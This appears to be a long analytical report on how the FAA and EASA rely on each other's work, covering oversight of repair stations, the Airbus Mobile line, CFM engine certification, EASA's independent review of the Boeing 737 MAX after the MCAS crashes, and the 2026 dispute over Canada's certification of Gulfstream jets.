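The FAA needs to trust both EASA and the national authorities that inspect most European stations. During the negotiations, inspectors visited national authorities to see which ones the agreement could include. The FAA audited EASA in January 2005 and returned in February 2006, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an Agreement* (2007). The original annex named the authorities the FAA would rely on. In 2015 the arrangement covered 18 countries, and since March 2021 the joint guidance has applied equally to the whole EU.

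An authority has to show that it has adequate laws, organisation, staff, training, procedures and records, an active inspection programme, and power over the companies it supervises. The FAA now leaves most of this assessment to EASA. The FAA and EASA's *Maintenance Annex Guidance* (2024) sets out the steps for an authority that has not done this work before:

1. The authority applies to EASA, which considers what it already knows from its own audits.
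2. The authority completes a questionnaire and submits its internal procedures.
3. EASA inspects the authority, including its files and its staff's training in the American conditions. The FAA may observe.
4. EASA sends the results to the FAA.
5. EASA checks the first application that the authority processes for the FAA.
6. EASA audits the authority again within two years of its first recommendation.

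If the FAA has been supervising that country's repair stations itself, it then has six months to hand them over. The FDA had no body like EASA to do this for it.

### Sampling and direct inspection

The FAA checks the results by visiting a sample of national authorities each year, chosen on factors such as the number of stations they supervise, the kind of work those stations do, earlier findings and complaints. In Lisbon, its team would read the Portuguese authority's inspection records, interview the inspectors, look at their training files and visit some of the repair stations. The authority has up to 90 days to produce a plan for correcting any faults in its own work.

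If the team finds a serious safety problem at a station, the Portuguese authority must immediately suspend, limit or revoke the station's approval. The station normally gets up to three months to correct a lesser problem. EASA sends similar teams to FAA offices and American stations, and it can act directly against a station with a serious problem.

The FAA can also inspect a European station directly when it has a specific safety concern, and it keeps the right to take enforcement action. If it loses confidence in a whole authority, it must first agree on a correction plan with EASA. If the authority misses the plan's deadline, the FAA can propose in writing that it stop accepting the authority's findings. The proposal goes to a joint maintenance board. If the board doesn't meet within 45 days, or can't agree within 90, the question goes to the Bilateral Oversight Board.

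The FAA would find it hard to quickly resume inspecting European repair stations itself. In 2005 it had 23 inspectors in London and Frankfurt and 458 approved stations in Europe, 163 of which came under older agreements with France, Germany and Ireland. It closed the London office in 2011 and the Frankfurt office in 2015, so its inspectors now have to fly in from the United States. They could investigate one doubtful station, but regular inspections in a country with dozens of stations would require staff the FAA no longer has in Europe.

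### The Inspector General's audit

The US Transportation Department's Inspector General audits the FAA. At the request of two members of Congress, the Inspector General's staff examined the European arrangement between January 2013 and May 2015. Their report, *FAA Has Not Effectively Implemented Repair Station Oversight in the European Union*, appeared on 16 July 2015.

The auditors randomly selected 8 of 16 European countries and 70 of the 260 repair stations there. Because they ran short of time, they concentrated on eight offices of the national authorities, which were responsible for 38 of the 70 stations. They interviewed all 35 inspectors at the eight authorities and 9 of the FAA's 13 inspectors in Frankfurt, and reviewed 26 repair station manuals.

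The FAA had met its deadline of 1 May 2013 for handing over 219 stations in 15 countries. But it had relied on questionnaires in which the national authorities assessed themselves. Seven of the eight that the auditors read were incomplete or unclear, and four had missing answers. The FAA's staff had no guidance on how many inspectors an authority needed, so they used their own judgement, and they passed all eight.

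The manuals were also weak. They should have contained procedures for meeting the American conditions, and European inspectors had approved them.

| What the manual should have covered | Manuals that fell short |
|---|---|
| A quality system that includes the FAA's requirements | 13 of 25 |
| Procedures for following manufacturers' manuals and safety orders | 4 of 15 |
| Procedures to ensure that certain staff know English | 14 of 15 |

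Only 7 of the 44 inspectors, American and European, remembered any training in how to fill in the inspection checklists, and 25 found the questions unclear. The auditors watched an FAA inspector find two breaches of US rules at a European station. The inspector didn't know how to record them because the form covered only the special conditions. EASA's form had room for other problems. FAA offices had 90 days to answer EASA's findings, but European authorities had no deadline, and one took nearly a year to deal with a finding about training.

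The FAA was also receiving less information than before. Its own inspectors had visited every year, whereas the European authorities reported every two years, and only on the American conditions and on safety-related problems. The FAA could have asked for the full inspection reports but had not pressed for them, because it believed that the agreement rested on trust and that asking would suggest a lack of confidence. This may be the audit's most worrying finding. The FDA routinely reads its partners' inspection reports without causing offence.

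The auditors did not report any unsafe repairs. A manual that only tells staff to know English may belong to a station where everyone speaks it well. The auditors also sampled only from the busiest offices, so their percentages may not hold for Europe as a whole. But the auditors did show that the FAA had declared the authorities ready without the evidence to know whether they were. ARSA's *More of the Same* criticised the report's reasoning as "old and familiar".

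The report made 12 recommendations. The FAA replied in June 2015 that it generally agreed, but gave no specific actions or dates, so the Inspector General counted all 12 as unresolved.

### Changes since the audit

The agencies revised their joint guidance on 9 September 2015, less than two months after the report. They rewrote the FAA's audit forms, added one for visits to European repair stations, and clarified the duties of the FAA's coordinators. Later versions address more of the report's criticisms. EASA now inspects a new authority instead of leaving it to assess itself, and European authorities have the same 90-day deadline as FAA offices. Inspectors on both sides need initial training in the agreement and should take a refresher course every two years.

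Several of these changes closely match the audit's recommendations, though the list of revisions doesn't link any of them to the audit. At least one weakness seems to remain. The auditors wanted the FAA to review and accept each authority's plan for correcting its faults, because an authority could otherwise submit a plan that didn't solve the problem. The 2024 procedure for sampling visits requires the authority to send a plan and report when it has finished, but has no step for the FAA to approve the plan.

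In March 2026 the Inspector General began the third in a series of audits of how consistently the FAA interprets and applies its policies, including those on repair stations, according to AIN's *Latest DOT IG Audit Underway of FAA Repair Station Oversight* (2026). Congress ordered the series in 2024. The audits do not specifically concern the European agreement, but the results matter to EASA, which relies on FAA offices across the United States to apply the same standards.

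### Airbus jets built in Alabama

Repair stations are normally supervised by the authority of the country they are in, but EASA supervises Airbus's factory in Mobile, Alabama. The factory assembles A320-family jets, which Airbus designs and also builds in Europe. EASA had given Airbus a single production approval in 2008, and the company wanted to extend it to Mobile instead of setting up a separate American system.

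The FAA agreed. In September 2014 the agencies signed the *Working Arrangement on the Airbus A320 Aircraft Family Final Assembly Line*, which divides the work as follows.

| Work at Mobile | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Supervision of production | EASA, under EU rules |
| Audits of the factory | EASA, with the FAA free to observe and entitled to the final report |
| Extra inspections or other supervisory tasks | The FAA, if EASA asks, using EU standards |
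| Export certificate for each aircraft | EASA, with FAA inspectors or their designees checking data and completing paperwork |
| Permits for flights before delivery | Airbus, under EASA's supervision |
| Airbus's procedure for meeting US requirements on those flights | Airbus, under the FAA's supervision |
| Maintenance before delivery | Airbus, under its EASA production approval |

Each jet gets a European export certificate, even if it is going to an American airline and never leaves the country. One of the first two aircraft on the line was an A321 for JetBlue, according to the trade publication AirInsight. The certificate states that the jet matches the design EASA approved and, for an American buyer, the design the FAA approved.

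This arrangement keeps one regulator, EASA, responsible for the whole Airbus production system. If inspectors in Mobile find badly drilled holes in a fuselage section from Europe, EASA can trace the problem to the factory that made the section without asking another authority for help. The disadvantage is that EASA's headquarters are far away in Cologne. The FAA has inspectors much closer, and EASA can train them in European rules and give them some of the work. Either agency can end the arrangement with three months' notice.

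Much more production depends on it now than in 2014. In October 2025 Airbus opened a second A320 assembly line at Mobile, which it said effectively doubled the site's A320 capacity (Airbus 2025).

### CFM engines

The American company GE and the French company Safran each own half of CFM International and share the design and production of its engines, so neither the FAA nor EASA is the obvious authority to certify them. The two agencies certify the engines jointly, and they issued original type certificates for the LEAP-1B on the same day, 4 May 2016. CFM International's *CFM LEAP-1B achieves joint EASA / FAA certification* (2016) describes the company as the only engine maker with this kind of dual approval.

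The FAA and EASA (2015) set out the process in another working arrangement, which they signed without changes in March 2018. It also lists contacts at the French aviation authority. CFM has held an EASA design organisation approval since 2005, and the arrangement provides for using GE's own certification unit, which is an FAA designee. A separate appendix covers supervision of production. The simplest division would be for the FAA to supervise GE's American factories and the European side to supervise Safran's in France, with each relying on the other for the factories it doesn't supervise.

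Joint certification avoids an argument over which country's regulator should lead, and neither regulator has to reopen a design the other has already reviewed. But both have to stay involved throughout, so it saves less work than ordinary validation. It suits a company with two equal partners that had been building engines together for more than 40 years by 2016. Most manufacturers have a clear home country, and for them it would mean paying for two full sets of regulators from the start.

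## The Boeing 737 MAX and Europe's return to independent review

The FAA and EASA jointly certified the Boeing 737 MAX's LEAP-1B engine, but the aircraft itself went through ordinary validation, in which the FAA led and EASA reviewed selected subjects. Both agencies approved the first model, the 737-8, in March 2017. By March 2019, two of these jets had crashed, killing 346 people. A primary cause of both crashes was a flight-control function that EASA had accepted without close review, relying on the judgement of the FAA, which had barely examined it either.

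### How one sensor could push the nose down

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. Regulators require an airliner to stay stable as it approaches a stall, and in some conditions the MAX lacked the required margin. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). At a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. EASA's test flights later confirmed that the MAX needed MCAS to comply fully with the rules, but could fly and land safely without it.

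MCAS was dangerous because it could switch on when it shouldn't. It relied on only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors, which are on either side of the nose. Just after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, the left sensor read 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3. The aircraft automatically commanded its nose down four times. The pilots lost control, and the jet crashed about six minutes into the flight with 157 people on board. Lion Air Flight 610 had crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 after a similar failure, killing 189.

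Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it. The crew of the Lion Air jet's previous flight did so, switching off the stabiliser's automatic control after three unwanted nose-down movements and landing safely. But a faulty sensor also set off several other warnings at once, and many MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew used the same switches but then could not move the stabiliser by hand.

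Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The lower rating allowed Boeing to do a less rigorous analysis.

### What the FAA had delegated to Boeing

The FAA lets a unit of Boeing employees approve designs and make findings of compliance on its behalf, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. A dedicated FAA office supervises the unit and makes the findings that the agency has not delegated.

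After the crashes, the FAA asked an international team, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how the agency had certified the MAX's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired the team. Its 28 other members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, including those of the EU, China and Indonesia. The team published its findings in October 2019 as *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*.

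The team found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals and findings on the MAX. Most aviation authorities delegate, and the team accepted that delegation can be safe with adequate supervision. But the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function" and limited involvement, so it could not independently judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS were adequate. The supervising office had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience of key parts of the project. The team also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA.

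Regulators had difficulty understanding MCAS partly because Boeing had changed it. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, where it was fairly benign, and then adapted it to low speeds, where it acted much more aggressively. Some certification documents still described the earlier version, and Boeing submitted no document that evaluated MCAS as one complete function. The FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of MCAS because the draft manual for flight crews no longer described it.

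The age of the design added to the problem. Boeing certified the MAX as a modification of an aircraft first approved in 1967, so unchanged parts could meet older rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for modified aircraft, but that the procedure dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes. Hart wrote in his covering letter that a complex aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe.

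The team had only a few months, and its charter let members make recommendations that the others did not share. Even so, a group that included FAA staff and several of the FAA's closest partners concluded that the agency did not properly understand what it had certified. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called this a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leading aviation regulator.

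### What EASA examined and what it missed

Boeing applied to both agencies in June 2012. EASA followed the 2015 edition of the joint procedures, before the quicker validation routes existed. It later described its work in the *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021).

EASA concentrated on the main new features it had heard about, new difficulties in showing compliance, and differences between European and American rules. It looked closely at the installation of the new engines, the electrically controlled wing spoilers, and the new cockpit displays. It also examined cybersecurity, wiring, damage from burst tyres, and how pilots would handle unreliable airspeed readings.

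MCAS was not on the list. According to EASA, it was "not adequately highlighted" to the agency as either a new or a critical function. MCAS may well have appeared somewhere in the documents, but a validating authority chooses what to review based on what the applicant and the home authority tell it. It has no obvious reason to spend time on a function they present as minor. The home authority did not know enough about MCAS to warn EASA properly.

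EASA's account also contains evidence that missing information was only part of the problem. When it re-examined the MAX after the crashes, it found faults in two subjects that it had covered the first time:

- **Wiring:** Damage to one bundle of wires between the cockpit and the tail could make the stabiliser move without a command. The wiring rules should have eliminated this risk.
- **Unreliable airspeed:** The procedure for pilots created an excessive workload. A failed angle-of-attack sensor would eventually lead a crew to this procedure.

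In both cases, EASA already knew that the subject mattered, but it had either not looked deeply enough or accepted the FAA's findings on the details. To the agency's credit, readers can work this out from its own account, although EASA blames the wiring fault on "the original 737 MAX certification" without mentioning its own review.

### Two ways of relying on a manufacturer

EASA also depends on manufacturers' engineers, but an approved design company declares compliance in its own name. After the crashes, Congress asked the GAO to compare the US and European systems. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (2022) found them largely similar, with important differences in how much the regulator checks.

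| Part of the process | FAA | EASA |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes findings inside the company | Employees acting on the FAA's behalf | The approved design organisation |
| Review before approval of the design | Completeness of the whole package, and findings in high-risk areas | Findings chosen by risk, as agreed earlier with the manufacturer |
| Check of the technical basis for the company's findings | Not customary | EASA's engineers evaluate it |
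| Scope of audits | The company's certification work | The company's certification work and every aspect of designing the aircraft |

Both agencies require the employees concerned to work independently and free from undue pressure. The international team heard that employees working on the MAX had faced pressure, which suggests that the American requirement did not fully work.

The European system looks better suited to catching something like MCAS. An EASA engineer who examined the technical basis might have asked why the analysis depended on a single sensor and a quick reaction from the pilots. But GAO based its description of European practice on EASA's written answers, and it could not measure whether either system produced safer aircraft. The comparison is therefore evidence of how much each regulator checks, but not of how many dangerous designs it catches.

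The stricter European checks also didn't apply to Boeing. The aviation agreement lets American companies follow US procedures, so EASA accepted findings from a process it would not have used for Airbus.

### From the first crash to the groundings

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency order about the MAX, warning that one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and possibly a crash. The order required new instructions for pilots but did not change the software. EASA endorsed the order and published it the same day.

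This was the second time EASA relied on the FAA's judgement of MCAS, and the first since it had been told about the hazard. EASA accepted that a written procedure would keep the aircraft safe while Boeing worked on a permanent fix, and the Ethiopian crash happened four months later.

EASA then stopped following the FAA's lead. On 11 March 2019, the day after the crash, the FAA told other countries that it was reviewing the planned changes to MCAS and pilot training. The same day, China's regulator ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the 737-8. On 12 March EASA suspended all 737-8 and 737-9 flights in Europe, citing technical evidence that the two accidents had similar causes. The ban included foreign airlines flying into or out of the EU. Canada and the FAA followed on 13 March.

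EASA grounded the MAX only a day before the FAA did. But the FAA, which had certified the plane and had the most information about it, still allowed it to fly after EASA, the main validating authority, had decided it was unsafe. Under the usual division of work, EASA would have expected the FAA to identify an unsafe condition first and would have adopted the FAA's order, as it had in November.

### EASA's four conditions

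On 1 April 2019 EASA told the FAA what it intended to do before it let the MAX fly again. Patrick Ky, its executive director, later presented its position to the European Parliament as four conditions:

1. EASA would approve Boeing's design changes itself, with no delegation to the FAA.
2. EASA would complete a broader independent review of the design.
3. Investigators would have to understand the two accidents sufficiently.
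4. MAX pilots would have to receive adequate training.

The first condition reversed the normal practice, in which the FAA checks most of the European requirements on EASA's behalf.

The second condition went further by reopening parts of the design not directly related to MCAS. EASA wanted to know whether Boeing had made the same kind of mistake elsewhere, which raised questions about how the company worked and, by extension, how well the FAA had supervised it.

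EASA stayed in the aviation agreement and continued to accept other American approvals. It also kept working with the FAA and the Canadian and Brazilian authorities on the MAX, but drew its own conclusions.

### The independent review

About 20 EASA experts worked on the MAX for around 20 months, according to EASA (2020). They audited Boeing and Collins Aerospace, which supplied the flight control computer, to check whether the companies followed proper development methods. EASA's pilots flew the aircraft and tested failures in simulators.

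The main correction was to the flight control computer. Its new software compares more information and stops any unintended nose-down command that the pilots could not easily overcome. No single failure, including that of an angle-of-attack sensor, should now be able to cause what happened in the crashes. Boeing also had to separate the wires to the stabiliser because EASA had decided to review more than MCAS.

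In its wider review, EASA examined the hazard assessments for six systems. It found no further unsafe condition, but it doubted whether Boeing had followed accepted practice. In several places it also disagreed with Boeing's assumptions about pilots. For example, Boeing had assumed that a pilot would notice a certain autopilot failure within half a second. EASA did not find enough evidence for this, so it allowed one second and changed the minimum height for using the autopilot.

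Boeing had also not suitably tested how a sensor failure would affect certain high-precision approaches, in which an aircraft follows a narrow path to the runway. EASA ran its own simulator tests, was not fully satisfied, and banned the MAX from flying these approaches for the time being. In other tests, EASA's pilots got results that differed from the predictions in Boeing's documents.

EASA concluded that the problems with how Boeing had developed MCAS "were not an isolated case". This is the best evidence that the independent review was worth doing. If EASA had checked only the new MCAS software, it would probably have missed the wiring fault and would not have learned that Boeing's safety assessments were weak in general.

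The review was not completely independent. The pandemic limited EASA's access to Boeing's engineering simulator, so EASA relied partly on the other authorities' tests for one failure case and planned to finish its own later. The official investigation of the Ethiopian crash was also still open, but EASA decided that the interim report of March 2020 explained enough for its purposes.

### Return to service

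The FAA published its final approval of the modified MAX on 20 November 2020. Four days later, EASA released its own proposed conditions for public comment. It issued the final version on 27 January 2021, more than 22 months after grounding the aircraft.

After their separate reviews, the two agencies required the same changes to the aircraft. European and American MAX jets have the same software and wiring, and the mandatory pilot training is broadly the same. The main differences were that EASA temporarily banned high-precision approaches and explicitly allowed pilots to switch off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Pilots could do this if a faulty sensor had triggered the shaker, so that it would not distract them.

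The final American and European requirements were similar partly because EASA had influenced both. The FAA and Boeing settled on the changes while EASA was asking questions and testing alongside them. At least one important change, the separation of the wires, came from a part of the review that EASA had chosen to extend. The similar result therefore doesn't show that the second review added little.

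EASA also agreed with Boeing on eight follow-up actions, four of which it tied to its validation of the largest model, the 737 MAX 10. One required Boeing to make the aircraft less dependent on its angle-of-attack sensors, first on the MAX 10 and later on jets already in service. The other three concerned Boeing's safety assessments and development methods. Boeing still needed the MAX 10 approval, and EASA used it to obtain improvements that it did not consider urgent enough to keep the existing aircraft grounded.

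The 2016 roadmap called for EASA to reduce its involvement in US projects, but Ky said the agency had stopped making those reductions. The change applied to large aircraft, and EASA kept simplifying its reviews of small ones.

### The reform of US law

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened it. The FAA must now review the underlying assumptions about how people will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. It must also approve each member of the units inside airliner manufacturers that do the delegated work, and managers who interfere with these employees can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that, like MCAS, can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots.

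In 2022 GAO reported that the FAA was considering further changes, such as wider use of technical advisory boards to assess new designs. These reforms matter to EASA because they improve the FAA findings it relies on. If the FAA understands a system like MCAS, it can warn EASA, which then does not have to discover the system on its own.

One provision barred the FAA, from the end of 2022, from certifying any airliner without a modern system for alerting the crew to failures. The MAX still used the older 737s' separate warning lights and messages, which EASA had also criticised. Boeing was still seeking approval for the last two MAX models, and a new alerting system would have made them different from the MAX jets airlines already had. Congress exempted both models in December 2022. In return, Boeing had to add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings,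 and to fit both to existing MAX jets within three years of the MAX 10's certification. These requirements closely resemble what EASA had sought in 2020 and 2021.

### The newer MAX models and the 777X

The FAA approved the smallest model, the MAX 7, in early August 2026 (Gulf News, *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*). It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, after nearly 1,000 test flights. *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification* (Haynes, 2026) describes this as the final regulatory hurdle before deliveries.

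That is true for American customers such as United and Delta. European airlines also need EASA's approval, and EASA was already validating both models in January 2021. Ryanair expects its first MAX 10 in January 2027 and wants 15 by the start of its summer schedule, according to *FAA vor Zulassung der Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026). Lufthansa took up an option for 20 in September 2026. Because EASA's decision affects some of Boeing's largest foreign customers, the agency has considerable influence over whether Boeing completes the four actions linked to the MAX 10.

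A software fault briefly held up the FAA's own decision. After an abandoned landing, some MAX jets could temporarily lose automatic control of their vertical path on the next approach. Boeing said pilots could land without this control and could restore it in a few steps. The company is preparing a permanent fix. US transport secretary Sean Duffy said on 30 September that he saw no safety concern. At the same event, he called for faster certification of new airliners and warned that China would otherwise beat the United States, according to *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren*. The FAA certified the MAX 10 less than three weeks later.

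Faster certification need not be careless, and the MAX 10 had taken many years. But EASA has to decide how far it can rely on the FAA, so it will want to know whether the FAA is saving time by cutting paperwork or by skipping the kind of questions that nobody asked about MCAS. The FAA is also returning some work to Boeing. In July 2026, *Boeing to be allowed to resume certifying airworthiness of its planes* (Funk, 2026) reported that the company would regain the role of issuing airworthiness certificates. These certificates cover individual finished aircraft, so this is separate from delegating findings on a new design.

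The larger 777X is even later. Boeing now aims to deliver the first one in 2027, about seven years later than it had planned. Lufthansa will be the first operator, so Boeing needs European approval for the first deliveries. In June 2026 the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, hoped to certify the first version, the 777-9, early in 2027, according to *Boeing* (2026), from the German trade site aero.de. The FAA had just let Boeing begin the largest remaining part of the flight tests, which includes stability, control and human factors, all of which were at issue in the MAX crashes.

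By September, Boeing was warning that some tests might slip into 2027 (*Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X*, 2026) because its GE9X engines still lacked approval (*Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*). Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* also predicts another delay. Stricter regulation does not explain the whole seven-year delay, because Boeing has repeatedly had to interrupt test flights to repair weaknesses, including in the parts that attach the engines.

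### Had recognition gone too far?

On one reading of the MAX case, mutual recognition had gone too far. EASA relied on the FAA, the FAA relied on Boeing, and nobody outside the company properly examined MCAS. Approval by two regulators made the aircraft look more thoroughly checked than it was. When EASA finally reviewed the aircraft itself, it found faults that had remained after both approvals.

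But the first failure was between the FAA and Boeing, and it would have happened even if the United States had no agreement with Europe. It's also uncertain whether a full European review before 2017 would have caught the problem. Twenty experts working full-time for 20 months would amount to about 33 years of one person's work, and EASA could not put that much work into every American airliner. Its experts also knew exactly where to start after the crashes, whereas before the crashes they would have been looking for one badly understood function in a large and fragmented set of documents. EASA did look at the wiring at the time and missed the fault.

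On the other reading, recognition worked because EASA kept the power to suspend an aircraft and re-examine it. EASA had issued its own approval, so it could suspend the aircraft without the FAA's consent. It still employed engineers and test pilots who could examine a Boeing design in detail. The joint procedures also let it reopen a certificate over an unsafe condition, so it could withdraw its trust from one aircraft, and partly from one manufacturer, without ending an agreement that covers thousands of other products.

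This reading is convincing for the period after March 2019, but it leaves out the 346 people who had already died. The power to ground the aircraft was also not a special benefit of the agreement, since China used it a day before EASA did. EASA stood out because it also had the expertise and access to carry out a review that Boeing and the FAA had to take seriously.

The case supports a narrower change than abandoning recognition. EASA needed to know which findings the FAA had made itself and which it had accepted from Boeing without understanding them. It also needed a way to check functions that nobody had described as new or critical, such as examining a few at random. Neither would have required a second full certification.

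The four months between the crashes are the strongest evidence against the idea that the safeguards worked. In November 2018 EASA already had the legal power to ground the MAX, which it used the following March, and it knew that a single faulty sensor could repeatedly force the nose down. But it had no analysis of its own to challenge the FAA's view that new instructions for pilots were enough, so the MAX kept flying in Europe until after the second crash.

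## Gulfstream jets in Canada and China's C919: validation under political pressure

After the MAX crashes, validating authorities had good reason to look harder at designs a trusted partner had already approved. But neither a manufacturer waiting for a certificate nor its government can easily tell a careful review from an obstructive one. In January 2026 the United States threatened to retaliate against Canada for not certifying four Gulfstream business jets. Around the same time, China appears to have held up Airbus deliveries because Europe had not certified the C919, a Chinese rival to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737.

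### The threat to Canadian aircraft

Gulfstream, an American company owned by General Dynamics, competes with Bombardier of Montreal in large business jets. On 29 January President Trump wrote on social media that Canada had "wrongfully, illegally, and steadfastly refused" to certify the Gulfstream G500, G600, G700 and G800. He said the United States was decertifying Bombardier's Global Express jets and all other aircraft made in Canada until Canada certified the Gulfstream jets. He also threatened a 50% tariff on Canadian aircraft.

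The US register includes about 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft, according to figures cited by the aviation blogger Faust (2026) in *Canadian aircraft decertification*. They include regional jets that serve small American cities. The White House said the next day that it did not mean aircraft already in service.

Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, approved all four Gulfstreams within 25 days of the threat. The application dates in the table come from Gulfstream, which confirmed them to the trade magazine AIN for its article *Gulfstream Confirms Delay over Canadian Type Certification of Business Jets* (2026).

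| Models | Application to Canada | Canadian approval | FAA exemption on fuel icing |
|---|---|---|---|
| G500, G600 | About six years earlier | 15 February 2026 | None needed |
| G700, G800 | 2024 | 23 February 2026 | Until 31 December 2026 |

Canada had not approved the G500 or G600 before February 2026, although accounts of the dispute conflicted on this. Transport Canada's *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2026) for the two jets is the first issue under a new certificate, and gives 15 February 2026 as the approval date for both. The approval covers only three individual aircraft, two G500s and one G600, which is narrower than the headlines suggested. Transport Canada must do a further review before it adds any others.

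### Ice in the fuel

The best-documented technical question concerned fuel icing on the G700 and G800. Jet fuel contains a little water, which can freeze inside the fuel pipes on a cold flight and then break loose all at once. In January 2008, ice released this way cut the fuel flow to both engines of a Boeing 777, which crash-landed short of the runway at Heathrow. The older rules assumed that ice would stay evenly spread through the fuel.

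After that accident, regulators wanted more proof. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) set a special condition for the G700, described in the CAA's *Fuel Feed Icing Threat* (2024). Gulfstream had to show either that the ice would stay evenly spread or that the whole fuel system, including the engines, could cope with a sudden release of ice. The company had planned to show this by analysis, as on earlier jets. But the earlier methods ignored the fuel pipes' route through the aircraft, so Gulfstream decided to run full-scale tests. It had not yet developed the test method or built the rig.

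In October 2023, Gulfstream asked the FAA for more time. In January 2024, the FAA exempted the G700 and G800 from certain fuel-icing rules until the end of 2026, according to JustHelicopters' *FAA extends Gulfstream G700, G800 fuel icing exemption through 2026*. According to Faust, the FAA wanted the certification tests done by the end of June 2026 and instructions for modifying existing jets by the end of September. Gulfstream could sell the jets in the meantime.

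The CAA also granted a three-year exception that required operators to check the lowest points of the fuel tanks for water, and drain them, at least every ten days. The CAA accepted this partly because the jets resembled earlier models with a good service record. EASA took a similar approach, and its *Type-Certificate Data Sheet* (2025) lists both jets.

Transport Canada objected to this approach when EASA consulted on it in 2024. According to Faust, it argued that draining the tanks doesn't remove water dissolved in the fuel, which can still separate and freeze as the fuel cools. It wanted Gulfstream to prove compliance with representative full-scale tests. The objection is reasonable, and Transport Canada made it long before the threat.

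### The questions about the G500 and G600

The FAA's fuel-icing exemption never applied to the G500 and G600, so fuel icing doesn't explain their longer delay. Transport Canada reportedly wanted more information about the feedback pilots get from the electronic flight controls on all four models (Niles, *Canadian Gulfstream Certifications Still Pending*). It also set a special condition for the G500 and G600 on flying without normal electrical power, which matters more when the controls are electronic. It approved this condition on 10 December 2025, seven weeks before the threat (Fliegerfaust, *Gulfstream certification*, 2026).

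The Canadian certificate adds nine requirements to the FAA's list for the G500 and eight for the G600, covering subjects such as stall warning, flap controls, and operation after the aircraft has stood in the cold. The data sheet lists them as part of the certification basis, to which countries routinely add their own rules. It doesn't support the account in Niles's *Canada Certifies G500, G600 With ‘Additional Requirements’*, which presents them as areas where the jets apparently fell short.

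Neither the reported questions nor the extra requirements account for six years. Gulfstream may have caused some of the delay by answering slowly or giving the Canadian application a low priority. A public record of when Transport Canada asked each question and when Gulfstream answered would settle much of the argument.

### What the agreement required of Canada

The United States and Canada signed a bilateral aviation safety agreement in 2000, and the FAA and Transport Canada have procedures for applying it to aircraft designs. In a statement to AIN, Gulfstream complained that its applications were still pending "despite" this agreement, but did not identify a deadline or provision that Canada had broken.

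As under the US–EU agreement, the validating authority can ask for more information before it approves a design. In the end, Canada's certificate for the G500 and G600 adopted the FAA's conditions and limitations with a few exceptions, such as leaving out the approval for steep approaches to landing. It uses their 17 December 2025 edition, so later American revisions don't automatically apply to Canadian aircraft.

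Canada was therefore entitled to ask questions about the Gulfstreams, and it had no obvious duty to accept an American exemption as proof that a design was safe. But regulators' agreement to use each other's work does little for a manufacturer if the second review can last six years without a decision or a public explanation.

### Whether the FAA could decertify Bombardier's jets

The president does not issue or revoke aircraft certificates. Under section 44709 of Title 49 of the US Code, the FAA's Administrator can suspend or revoke one after deciding that safety and the public interest require it. The statute requires both, though Faust paraphrases it as safety *or* the public interest, which could allow revocation over a trade grievance. The certificate holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which normally puts the order on hold unless the FAA declares an emergency.

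The FAA also bases its certificate for a Bombardier jet on its own finding about the design, and a slow Canadian review of a Gulfstream is no evidence against that finding. AIN reports that lawyers and industry experts at a London conference generally agreed that the proposed decertification had no legal basis.

The White House's narrower version, which would have affected only new aircraft, had a similar problem. US law requires the FAA to issue an airworthiness certificate once it finds that an aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA would have had more freedom to delay validating future Canadian designs, since it could always ask more questions, but that would have been much like the treatment Gulfstream was complaining about.

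Regulators have withdrawn recognition for political reasons before. In March 2022 EASA suspended the type certificates of Russian aircraft as part of the EU's response to the invasion of Ukraine. A month later the FAA downgraded Russia's safety rating for failing to meet international standards but, according to AIN, left the type certificates in place.

The tariff was the more credible threat, because Congress has given the president several powers to impose tariffs. Faust expected the formal process to take weeks or months. But the United States is Bombardier's largest market, so even an uncertain threat could have made customers hesitate.

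### Protecting Bombardier or giving in to a threat

The argument that Canada was protecting Bombardier starts with the delay. The FAA and EASA had approved all four Gulfstreams, and Transport Canada had not publicly explained what it still needed. By contrast, the FAA approved Bombardier's new Global 8000 in December 2025, only weeks after Transport Canada did. Faust argues that a refusal can be technically defensible and still interfere with the market.

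Other evidence makes deliberate protection less likely. Transport Canada had recorded its objection to the icing exemption in 2024. The UK had also not yet approved the G800. The UK CAA's *Type-Certificate Data Sheet* (2024) lists the G700 but not the G800. The CAA added the G800 in the next edition, the UK CAA's *Type-Certificate Data Sheet* (2026), on 27 March 2026, a month after Canada's approval, though it may have received the application later than Transport Canada did. Bombardier also had far more to lose from American retaliation than it could gain by keeping a few Gulfstreams out of Canada.

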